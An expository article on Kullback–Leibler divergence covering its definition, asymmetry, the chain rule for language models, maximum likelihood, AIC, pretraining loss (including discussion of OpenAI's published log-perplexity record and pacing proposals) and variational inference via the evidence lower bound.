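# Kullback–Leibler divergence in maximum likelihood, variational inference and RLHF

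## What KL divergence is: definition, non-negativity and asymmetry

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them usually changes its value. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it into statistics in 1951. Textbooks also call it relative entropy, and older ones call it information for discrimination or directed divergence.

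Machine learning uses KL divergence in several places. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable, amounts to minimising a KL divergence. Variational inference, a family of methods for approximating distributions that are too complicated to compute, minimises a KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, developers subtract a KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to the one it started from. The formula is the same each time, but the order of the distributions matters a good deal.

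### Evidence per observation

In 1948 Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of compressing and transmitting messages. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended his definition of information to distributions of any kind, with a statistical problem in mind. They measured the difference between two populations by how hard it is, even with the best test, to tell which one a sample came from.

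Suppose that an observation x came from one of two sources, and write P(x) for its probability under the first and Q(x) for its probability under the second. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of data, takes a simple form in logarithms:

ln(odds on P after seeing x) = ln(odds on P before) + ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The last term, the log-likelihood ratio, measures the evidence x provides for P over Q. It is positive when x is more likely under P, negative when x is more likely under Q, and zero when x is equally likely under both. The KL divergence is the average of this term over x drawn from P.

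For example, a coin might be fair under P but land heads nine times in ten under Q. Each head then adds ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.588 to the evidence for the fair coin, and each tail adds ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.609. If the coin is fair, the evidence for it averages about 0.511 per toss, and ten tosses that split evenly turn even odds into odds of about 165 to 1 in its favor. If the coin is biased, the evidence against the fair coin averages only 0.368 per toss, and a typical run of nine heads and one tail turns even odds into odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of the biased coin. Evidence for the true hypothesis therefore accumulates faster on average when the coin is fair, which is the asymmetry of KL divergence in its original setting.

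In *Hypothesis Testing and KL Divergence*, Nowak considers independent observations drawn from a third distribution, R. By the law of large numbers, the average evidence for P over Q approaches its expected value, KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P), as the sample grows. A long sample therefore comes to favour whichever hypothesis has the smaller KL divergence from R, even if both are wrong. When R is P, the second term is zero and the limit is KL(P‖Q).

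Before Kullback and Leibler, Abraham Wald had used the same average in his work on sequential testing without naming it. Harold Jeffreys had studied the sum of the two directions, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), as an aid to choosing prior probabilities. Kullback and Leibler called this sum the "divergence", a word that later came to mean the one-directional quantity. As Verdú (2024) recounts in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, Herman Chernoff then used the quantity in the theory of hypothesis testing, and soon afterwards Ivan Sanov used it in the theory of large deviations, which concerns the probabilities of very unusual samples.

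### The definition

A probability distribution P over a list of outcomes gives each outcome x a probability P(x), and these probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes with positive probability form the support of P. The expectation of a quantity f(x), also called its average under P, is the sum of P(x) f(x) over all outcomes, so more likely outcomes count more.

Take as the quantity −ln P(x), which is near zero for an outcome that P makes almost certain and large for one that P makes rare. Its average under P is the entropy of P, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. Now suppose that the outcomes still come from P but an observer scores them with a different distribution Q. The average under P of −ln Q(x) is the cross-entropy. The KL divergence is the second average minus the first:

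KL(P‖Q) = cross-entropy − entropy = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summing over x

For the coin, the entropy of P is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 ≈ 1.204, and the difference is again 0.511. Natural logarithms give these values in nats, while base-2 logarithms would give them in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Shannon's theory of codes gives the subtraction a practical meaning. The code with the shortest average length for messages from P uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, so common outcomes get short codewords. For example, if four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 bits per symbol, which is exactly the entropy. A code designed for four equally likely symbols would use two bits for each. The extra 0.25 bits per symbol is the KL divergence of the true distribution relative to the uniform one. TU Berlin's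 *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)* describes KL(P‖Q) in general as the expected extra length from using a code designed for Q when the true distribution is P.

The cross-entropy of any distribution P over n outcomes with the uniform distribution is ln n, so the entropy of P equals ln n minus the KL divergence of P relative to the uniform distribution. Raising the entropy of P therefore reduces its KL divergence relative to the uniform distribution.

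For a continuous quantity such as a length, any single exact value has probability zero. A density p(x), whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval, takes the place of P(x), and an integral takes the place of the sum:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. A uniform distribution on an interval of length one half has entropy ln(1/2) ≈ −0.693, and switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 to the entropy of any distribution over lengths. The cross-entropy shifts by the same amount, so the KL divergence does not depend on the units. Verdú covers discrete and continuous distributions with a single definition, the expectation of the logarithm of the density of P relative to Q.

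Bell curves (normal distributions) have a closed formula. If P has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and Q has mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂, then

KL(P‖Q) = (m₁ − m₂)²/(2s₂²) + ln(s₂/s₁) + s₁²/(2s₂²) − 1/2

When the two standard deviations are equal, the terms after the first cancel, leaving half the square of the difference between the means, with that difference measured in standard deviations.

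### Why it is never negative

Individual terms of the sum can be negative, as the head in the coin example was. Their average cannot be. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: for every positive number t,

ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1

To see this, consider the gap t − 1 − ln t. Its slope is 1 − 1/t, which is negative below t = 1 and positive above it, so the gap has its minimum at t = 1, where it equals zero.

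If Q gives probability zero to some outcome that P allows, KL(P‖Q) is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, take any outcome x in the support of P and put t = Q(x)/P(x). The fact above becomes

ln(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Q(x)/P(x) − 1

Multiply both sides by P(x) and add up over the support of P. The left side becomes −KL(P‖Q), because turning a ratio upside down changes the sign of its logarithm. On the right, the first part adds up the probability that Q gives to the support of P, and the second part adds up to 1:

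−KL(P‖Q) ≤ Q(support of P) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because no set of outcomes has probability greater than 1. Hence KL(P‖Q) ≥ 0.

Equality requires t = 1, and therefore Q(x) = P(x), at every outcome in the support of P. These probabilities add up to 1, so Q is zero at every other outcome and the two distributions are identical. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums, except that p and q may differ on a set of points whose total probability is zero.

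Mathematicians usually call the result Gibbs' inequality, after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* calls it the Shannon inequality and states it in the equivalent form that entropy never exceeds cross-entropy. For coding, this means that a code built for the wrong distribution is never shorter, on average, than the code built for the right one. For evidence, it means that individual observations from a source may favor a different source, but on average they never do.

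### Asymmetry and infinite values

Written out in full, the two directions for the coin, with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), are

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Swapping P and Q flips the sign of each logarithm, which on its own would only change the sign of the total. The asymmetry arises because the swap also changes the weights. The tail, where the two distributions disagree most, has weight 0.5 in the first line and 0.1 in the second. Some pairs happen to give the same value both ways, such as the four-symbol distribution and the uniform one, at 0.25 bits.

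The difference grows without limit as one distribution approaches zero somewhere. Keep P fair and let the probability of tails under Q shrink:

| Probability of tails under Q | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL(Q‖P), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.001 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0.000001 | 6.215 | 0.693 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

In the last row, Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has probability 0.5 under P. The term 0.5 ln(0.5/0) has no finite value, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite by convention. The same outcome contributes nothing to KL(Q‖P), because t ln t tends to zero as t approaches zero, and KL(Q‖P) is ln 2. In general, KL(P‖Q) can be finite only if the support of P lies inside the support of Q.

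The Grand Locus illustrates the rule with a cipher. Suppose German messages use 27 letters, including ß, while messages to Italy use only the other 26 because Italian typewriters have no ß, and that all available letters are equally likely. For messages to Italy, the divergence relative to the German distribution is ln(27/26) ≈ 0.0377 nats, so each letter improves the odds on Italy by about 3.8 per cent. A reader who starts from even odds needs about 80 letters without a ß to reach 20 to 1. In the other direction, for German messages, the divergence is infinite because a single ß rules out Italy, although a German message of 80 letters still has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no ß.

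When there are infinitely many outcomes, KL divergence can be infinite even if both distributions have the same support. For example, the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, gives positive density to every real number, as the normal distribution does. But its KL divergence relative to a normal distribution is infinite, because the normal density falls so fast in the tails that the average log ratio under the Cauchy distribution is infinite.

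These properties determine what happens when someone adjusts a distribution Q to bring it close to a fixed distribution P. KL(P‖Q) averages over outcomes from P, so it is large when outcomes that are common under P are rare under Q. Minimising it pushes Q to spread over everything that P produces, even if Q then gives some probability to outcomes that P never produces. KL(Q‖P) averages over outcomes from Q, so it is large when Q produces outcomes that are rare under P. Q may then drop whole regions of P with only a moderate increase in the divergence.

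Let Q be P restricted to a set of outcomes E and rescaled so that its probabilities add to 1. Then Q(x)/P(x) = 1/P(E) for every x in E, so KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(E)). Discarding half of the probability gives a divergence of 0.693 nats, and discarding 99 per cent gives 4.6 nats. In the other direction, KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever the discarded outcomes have any probability under P.

Bell curves show a milder version of the same contrast. For two curves centred at zero, a narrow one with standard deviation 1 and a wide one with standard deviation 2, the divergence is 0.318 nats with the narrow curve first and 0.807 nats with the wide curve first. The second figure is larger because values drawn from the wide curve often fall far out in the tails of the narrow one. When a single bell curve is fitted to a fixed distribution with two peaks, the direction of the divergence also affects where the fitted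 curve lies.

### Why KL is not a metric

A metric is a mathematical distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence meets only the first requirement, which limits its use as a metric, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2 show. The divergence between neighbouring distributions is 1/2, so the two steps sum to 1, but the divergence between the first and third is 2²/2 = 2. Jeffreys' symmetrised sum also violates the inequality, because it doubles every number in this example.

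KL divergence behaves more like the square of a distance. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads probability 0.51, the divergence is about 0.0002 nats in either direction. Raising Q's probability of heads to 0.52 doubles its deviation from P and quadruples the divergence, to about 0.0008 nats. The asymmetry nearly disappears when two distributions are close together. If they also belong to a smoothly varying family, the divergence is approximately half the squared change in the parameter times the Fisher information, an older measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. Kullback and Leibler noted that their information and Ronald Fisher's were different but related concepts.

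Pinsker's inequality gives a squared relation that also holds when the distributions are far apart. Under this inequality, the KL divergence, in nats, is at least twice the square of the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For the two coins that difference is 0.4, so the bound is 0.32, and the divergences in the two directions, 0.368 and 0.511, both exceed it. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees that P and Q give every event similar probabilities in absolute terms. The KL divergence can still be large when the probabilities are similar, as the last two rows of the table show. Changing the probability of tails from one in a million to zero hardly alters any probability but makes KL(P‖Q) infinite.

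### Sequences and the chain rule

A language model is a distribution over texts, built up one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, including a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, y₂, …, y_T) is the product of these conditional probabilities. For two models P and Q the logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum:

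ln(P(y)/Q(y)) = Σ ln( P(y_t | earlier tokens) / Q(y_t | earlier tokens) ), summing over positions t

Now average both sides over responses from P. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) for whole responses. On the right, take each position in two stages. Hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next token as P would produce it; by definition, this gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the earlier tokens, which also come from P. The result is the chain rule:

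KL(P‖Q) = average over y from P of Σ KL( P(next token | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(next token | earlier tokens) )

The KL divergence between two models of whole texts is thus the expected sum of the divergences at each token, over texts sampled from the first model. In a two-token example, the first token is A or B, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) under P and (0.9, 0.1) under Q. After A, the models give identical probabilities for the second token; after B, they again give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.511 ≈ 0.766, while KL(Q‖P) = 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 ≈ 0.405. The divergence after B has weight 0.5 in KL(P‖Q) but only 0.1 in KL(Q‖P), because these are the probabilities of B under P and Q. A disagreement after an opening that the first model never generates would not count at all.

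Because the per-token divergences add up, the total grows with the length of the response. An average of 0.01 nats per token is a very small difference at any one position, but over a 500-token response it adds up to 5 nats, which means a typical response is about 148 times as probable under the first model as under the second. Any reported KL divergence between language models must therefore be labeled as per token or per response. Real models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence from sampled text.

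The chain rule also yields the main theorem of the 1951 paper. If we split an observation into a summary and the detail it leaves out, the divergence for the full observation is the divergence for the summary plus the average divergence for the detail, and the second term cannot be negative. Kullback and Leibler stated the general result that no statistical operation on a sample can increase the information in it, and that the information stays the same only if the summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it loses nothing relevant to telling the hypotheses apart.

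For language models, the KL divergence over whole responses is therefore an upper bound on the divergence for any single feature of them, such as their length or whether they contain an insult. This bound can still allow a large difference. If 1 per cent of responses from Q have some property and the total KL(P‖Q) is 2 nats, up to 58 per cent of responses from P can have it.

### Forward and reverse

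When one distribution is a fixed target and the other is a model being trained, KL(target‖model) is called the forward KL, and its average is taken under the target. KL(model‖target) is called the reverse KL, and its average is taken under the model. In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy, π, and the KL penalty measures how much it differs from a frozen reference model, π_ref. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is a reverse KL if the reference model is treated as the target.

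The use of these labels varies between papers, and some swap "forward" and "reverse". Wording varies too. Many writers read KL(P‖Q) as the divergence of P from Q, whereas Nowak uses "of p from q" for the integral that averages over q, which is KL(q‖p) in the notation here. The formula removes the ambiguity because the average is taken over the distribution written first.

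## Maximum likelihood as minimising forward KL

Ronald Fisher made maximum likelihood a general method of statistics in the 1920s, three decades before Kullback and Leibler wrote their paper. The method selects, from a family of distributions, the one under which the observed data are most probable. For discrete data, this is also the distribution in the family with the smallest forward KL from the data.

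### The identity

Let Q_θ be a family of distributions with parameters θ, which might be a coin's probability of heads or the billions of weights in a language model. Let x₁, …, x_n be independent observations. The probability of the whole sample under Q_θ is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm, changing its sign and dividing by n gives the average negative log-likelihood:

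L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln Q_θ(x_i), summing over observations i

A larger probability has a larger logarithm, so the θ that makes the sample most probable is the θ that makes L smallest.

Now group the equal observations together. Write P̂(x) for the fraction of the sample that equals x; these fractions form the empirical distribution. The sum becomes −Σ P̂(x) ln Q_θ(x), taken over outcomes, which is the cross-entropy of P̂ with Q_θ. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, and therefore

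L(θ) = entropy of P̂ + KL(P̂‖Q_θ)

The entropy depends only on the data, so any change in θ changes L and the KL divergence by the same amount, and the same θ minimises both. Because KL divergence is never negative, L cannot fall below the entropy of the data, and it can equal that entropy only if some member of the family matches every observed frequency.

Suppose that ten tosses of a coin give seven heads. The entropy of the observed frequencies (0.7, 0.3) is 0.611 nats. A fair-coin model gives every toss probability 0.5, so its average negative log-likelihood is ln 2 = 0.693, and the identity reads 0.693 = 0.611 + 0.082. Other models give:

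| Model's probability of heads | Average negative log-likelihood | Entropy of the data | KL(data‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.611 | infinite |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.7. Over all ten tosses, the fair coin's log-likelihood is 0.82 nats lower, so the observed sequence is about 2.3 times as probable under the 0.7 coin.

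### The sample and its source

The identity is exact for a sample of any size, but it concerns the forward KL from the sample's empirical distribution, which can differ from the distribution that generated the sample. A fair coin gives exactly seven heads in ten tosses about 12 per cent of the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is then 0.7. The forward KL from the empirical distribution to this model is zero, but the forward KL from the fair coin is 0.087 nats. In three tosses, a fair coin gives all heads with probability 1/8. The model then assigns tails zero probability, so the forward KL from the fair coin to the model is infinite.

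A separate, large-sample statement connects the estimate to the source. If the observations come from a distribution P, the law of large numbers makes L(θ) approach the cross-entropy of P with Q_θ, so for large n

L(θ) ≈ entropy of P + KL(P‖Q_θ)

Under some conditions, minimising L then approximately minimises the forward KL from the source. For the minimising θ to converge, L must approach its limit uniformly over the family, and a family flexible enough to memorise any sample can violate this condition.

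For continuous data, maximising likelihood is no longer equivalent to minimising KL(P̂‖Q_θ), but the large-sample result still holds. The empirical distribution of n measured lengths puts probability 1/n on each of n points, whereas a density gives any single point probability zero. KL(P̂‖Q_θ) is therefore infinite for every θ, so minimising it cannot select a θ. The likelihood can still be defined using the density q_θ(x_i) in place of the probability. As n grows, its average negative logarithm approaches the entropy of the source (which can be negative) plus KL(P‖Q_θ).

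If a ruler records lengths to the nearest δ, each recorded value x_i has a probability of about q_θ(x_i) × δ under the model, and the KL divergence from the recorded data to the model is finite. The divergence contains the term ln(1/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so it is infinite when the values are treated as exact. This term is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which model fits best.

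For normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation, −ln q_θ(x) is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance between x and the mean. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the mean that minimises the average squared error, so least squares also minimises a forward KL in large samples.

### Akaike's criterion

The gap between sample and source matters most when the candidate models differ in size. A family with more parameters can always fit the sample at least as well as a smaller family inside it, so comparing maximised likelihoods alone favours the larger one. In *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (1973), Hirotugu Akaike treated maximum likelihood as an attempt to minimise the forward KL from the source, and asked how far off the maximised likelihood is as an estimate of that divergence.

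Let θ* be the parameters whose distribution is nearest to the source in forward KL, θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate and k the number of parameters. In large samples, θ̂ beats θ* on the data used for fitting by about k/2 nats on average, because the fitting has picked up some of the noise. On a fresh sample of the same size, θ̂ does worse than θ* by about k/2 nats, for the same reason. The maximised log-likelihood therefore overstates performance on new data by about k nats. Subtracting k and multiplying by −2, by convention, gives the Akaike information criterion:

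AIC = 2k − 2 ln(maximised likelihood)

The model with the lowest AIC has the lowest estimated forward KL from the source. The entropy of the source is unknown, but it is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when two models are compared. AIC can therefore rank models, but it doesn't measure how far any of them is from the source.

For seven heads in ten tosses, the fair coin has no free parameters and an AIC of 13.86. The coin with adjustable bias has one parameter and an AIC of 2 + 12.22 = 14.22, so the fair coin ranks first. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the order reverses, with AICs of 138.6 for the fair coin and 124.2 for the adjustable one. The correction of k relies on a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, and on a family that contains the source or comes close to it. When neither holds, a more direct method is to compute the average negative log-likelihood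 on held-out data, which were not used in the fitting.

### When every model in the family is wrong

The econometrician Halbert White studied maximum likelihood estimation when no member of the family equals the source. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), he showed that, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the member with the smallest KL(P‖Q_θ), provided that member is unique. Peter Huber had proved convergence under weak conditions in 1967, and Akaike had stressed its interpretation in terms of information. White combined the two and derived the consequences for standard errors and tests.

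The standard errors can be wrong even when the estimate is good. Suppose we fit a normal distribution with standard deviation fixed at 1 to data whose true standard deviation is 2. The estimated mean still converges to the true mean, but the usual formula assumes the model is correct and gives a standard error of 1/√n instead of 2/√n. White's formula recovers the right value by estimating the variability of the log-likelihood's slope from the data.

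The model nearest to the data in forward KL can also differ from the summary one would want. For example, half the data might come from a bell curve centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, each with standard deviation 1. A single bell curve fitted by maximum likelihood matches the mean and variance of the data, so it is centred at 0 with standard deviation 3.16. Its peak lies where there are almost no data, and its density there is about 28 times the true density. Yet the forward KL from the data to this curve is only 0.46 nats, compared with 8.3 nats for a curve that fits the right-hand peak perfectly and ignores the left.

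### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining, the longest stage of building a language model, is maximum likelihood applied to a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the loss for the next position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity because perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 1.39 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

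By the chain rule, the token losses in a document add up to the negative log-probability of the whole document. Pretraining therefore minimises the forward KL from the text to the model, and the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text. For example, if a program file contains a randomly generated key of 32 hexadecimal digits, the key adds 32 × ln 16 ≈ 89 nats to the loss of any model that has not seen it.

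*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a lower loss means a shorter code in Shannon's theory of codes.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a smaller set of example responses to prompts, usually counting only the response tokens. It minimises the forward KL from the example writers to the model, averaged over prompts. The best possible model under this loss reproduces the writers' frequencies. If 70 per cent of them answer a question briefly and 30 per cent at length, the model does the same, and if 5 per cent make a particular mistake, the model makes it in 5 per cent of its answers. In both stages, the loss is averaged over the text in the data, so it does not measure what happens after a sequence of tokens that only the model would write. Reinforcement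 learning differs in this respect, and the difference also matters in later comparisons of how much each method makes a model forget.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models (its models straight after pretraining). He proposed that developers use the measure to agree on limits to the pace of AI development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for the evaluation organisation METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5 measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted to the data meet in February 2026, when log-perplexity began falling 7.1 times as fast, at about 0.156 nats a year instead of about 0.022.

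Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year at first, and then by about 14 per cent a year. In compression terms, the faster rate saves about 0.225 bits per token each year, or 28 bytes on a 1,000-token file. Because the test set is fixed, its entropy cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's, just as the entropy of the source cancels when AICs are compared. The forward KL from the test data to the model thus falls by the same amount as the loss.

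The level of the loss is harder to interpret, since nobody knows the entropy of the code, which sets the floor on the loss. If the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.5 nats and the floor is 0.4, the model has removed half of its remaining KL divergence. If the floor is 0.1, it has removed a fifth. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports the unknown floor as one of four difficulties that Pachocki raised. The others are that laboratories are hard to compare, that perplexity is not linked to evaluations that could guide action, and that it leaves out progress made after pretraining.

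Even the differences in loss per token depend on how each model splits text into tokens. A file of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 1 nat per token has a total loss of 1,000 nats. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss rises to 1.11 nats per token, although the model predicts the file no worse. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* removes this effect by converting the average loss to a total for the text and dividing by a common token count. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI's figures do not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. That change came almost two years before the break in the trend, so it would distort the early part of the record more than the recent acceleration. The same article relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that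 the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out data.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary of METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that OpenAI may have caught up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sharp break with no lasting change in the pace of research. We cannot tell which happened from the loss record alone, because a backlog and a lasting speed-up look the same over nine months.

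Capability can also rise while the loss hardly changes. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later, in OpenAI's chart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage.

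Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the improvement in models' capability is not reflected in their loss. Among reasoning models with public weights, he estimated that capability scores for base models of the same perplexity rose over time 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, but he is unsure that it applies to the leading closed models.

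The discrepancy also runs the other way, since Techkoll reports that the break in OpenAI's loss appears in neither METR's capability index nor that of the research group Epoch AI. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of written reasoning, and that this skill can change test scores separately from the loss.

Loss tracks capability loosely, partly because it is an average over tokens. If one token in every thousand decides whether a program works, and a new model raises the probability of the right choice from 50 to 99 per cent, the average loss falls by less than 0.001 nats. A model with a lower loss can even make more mistakes. On a series of two-way choices, a model that always gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51 nats and always ranks the right option first. Another model gives the right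 option 99 per cent nine times in ten and 40 per cent the tenth time. Its loss is only 0.10 nats, but it ranks the wrong option first in a tenth of the cases. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the Transformer, the standard design of language models, and concludes that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

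### The cost of leaving something out

Larsen and his co-authors note that a company could evade a limit on perplexity by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. They present this as an obvious trick that auditors would catch, but it also illustrates the extreme case of forward KL's penalty for omissions, which is infinite when a model gives zero probability to text that occurs in the data.

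When a model gives some material too little probability, but not zero, the forward KL depends on how common that material is. Suppose a tenth of all documents are in French and a model is perfect except that it gives French too little probability. If it gives French 1 per cent, the forward KL is 0.14 nats per document. At one in a million, it is 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit, but only logarithmically, as the probability approaches zero. For a kind of document that makes up a millionth of the data, even a probability a million times too small adds only about 0.00001 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore forces a model to cover everything common in its data, but the model can badly underrepresent rare material with hardly any effect on the loss.

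Forward KL penalises a model much less for producing things that the data do not contain than for missing things that they do. If a model samples from the data distribution 90 per cent of the time and writes nonsense otherwise, every real document is 0.9 times as probable as it should be, and the forward KL is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats per document. The kind of nonsense does not affect this figure, because forward KL is an average over real documents only.

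Because of this tolerance, a model that is perfect except for a 1 per cent chance of a nonsensical token at each position has a loss only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, yet 99.3 per cent of its 500-token responses contain at least one such token. Many systems therefore discard the least probable tokens when they generate text. The output reads better, but the resulting distribution gives probability zero to some real sentences, so its forward KL from the data can be infinite.

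## Variational inference: approximating a posterior by minimising reverse KL

Maximum likelihood needs the probability that a model gives to each observation. In many models, this probability is impractical to compute because the model explains each observation by unobserved quantities, called hidden or latent variables. For example, a model might explain a patient's symptoms by diseases, or a customer's purchases by tastes. Variational inference approximates the distribution over these variables with a simpler one, chosen by minimising a reverse KL.

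### Hidden variables and the evidence

Write x for the observed data and z for the hidden variables. The model consists of a prior p(z), which gives the probability of each hidden value before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(x|z), which gives the probability of the data for each hidden value. Their product is the joint probability p(z, x). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over z after the data have been taken into account:

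p(z|x) = p(z, x)/p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z), summing over z

The numerator is easy to compute for any one z. The denominator, called the evidence, is hard to compute because it sums over every combination of hidden values. *An Introduction to Variational Methods for Graphical Models* (Jordan, Ghahramani and colleagues, 1999) describes a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. Each disease is present or absent, so the direct sum has 2⁶⁰⁰ terms, a number with 181 digits. Exact algorithms can shorten such sums when the hidden variables fall into nearly separate groups, but here a symptom that several diseases can cause links all of those diseases.

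Clustering has the same difficulty. If each of n data points came from one of K clusters, there are Kⁿ ways to assign the points to clusters (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016, *Variational Inference*). With three clusters and 100 points, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ assignments.

The established alternative to exact calculation is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the values of z that, in the long run, visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC is exact in the limit but often slow. Variational inference instead searches a family of simple distributions q(z) for the member with the smallest KL(q‖p(z|x)). Blei and colleagues would use MCMC on a small data set that took 20 years to collect, and variational inference to fit a model of a billion documents for a search engine.

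### The evidence lower bound

The posterior appears in the quantity to be minimised, which seems to make the search impossible. A rearrangement of Bayes' rule removes the problem. For every z in the support of the posterior, p(x) = p(z, x)/p(z|x). Take logarithms, then add and subtract ln q(z):

ln p(x) = ln(p(z, x)/q(z)) + ln(q(z)/p(z|x))

The left side is the same for every z, so averaging over z from q leaves it unchanged. On the right, the second term becomes a KL divergence:

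ln p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p(z|x))

ELBO(q) = average under q of [ln p(z, x) − ln q(z)]

KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln p(x), hence the name "evidence lower bound". The evidence is unknown, but it does not depend on q, so any change in q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. We can therefore minimise the divergence without computing it. In maximum likelihood, we could likewise ignore the entropy of the data because it does not depend on the model's parameters.

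The ELBO also has a second form, which follows from splitting p(z, x) into prior and likelihood:

ELBO(q) = average under q of ln p(x|z) − KL(q‖prior)

The first term favours hidden values that explain the data well, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. (The RLHF objective has this form too, with a reward in place of the log-likelihood.)

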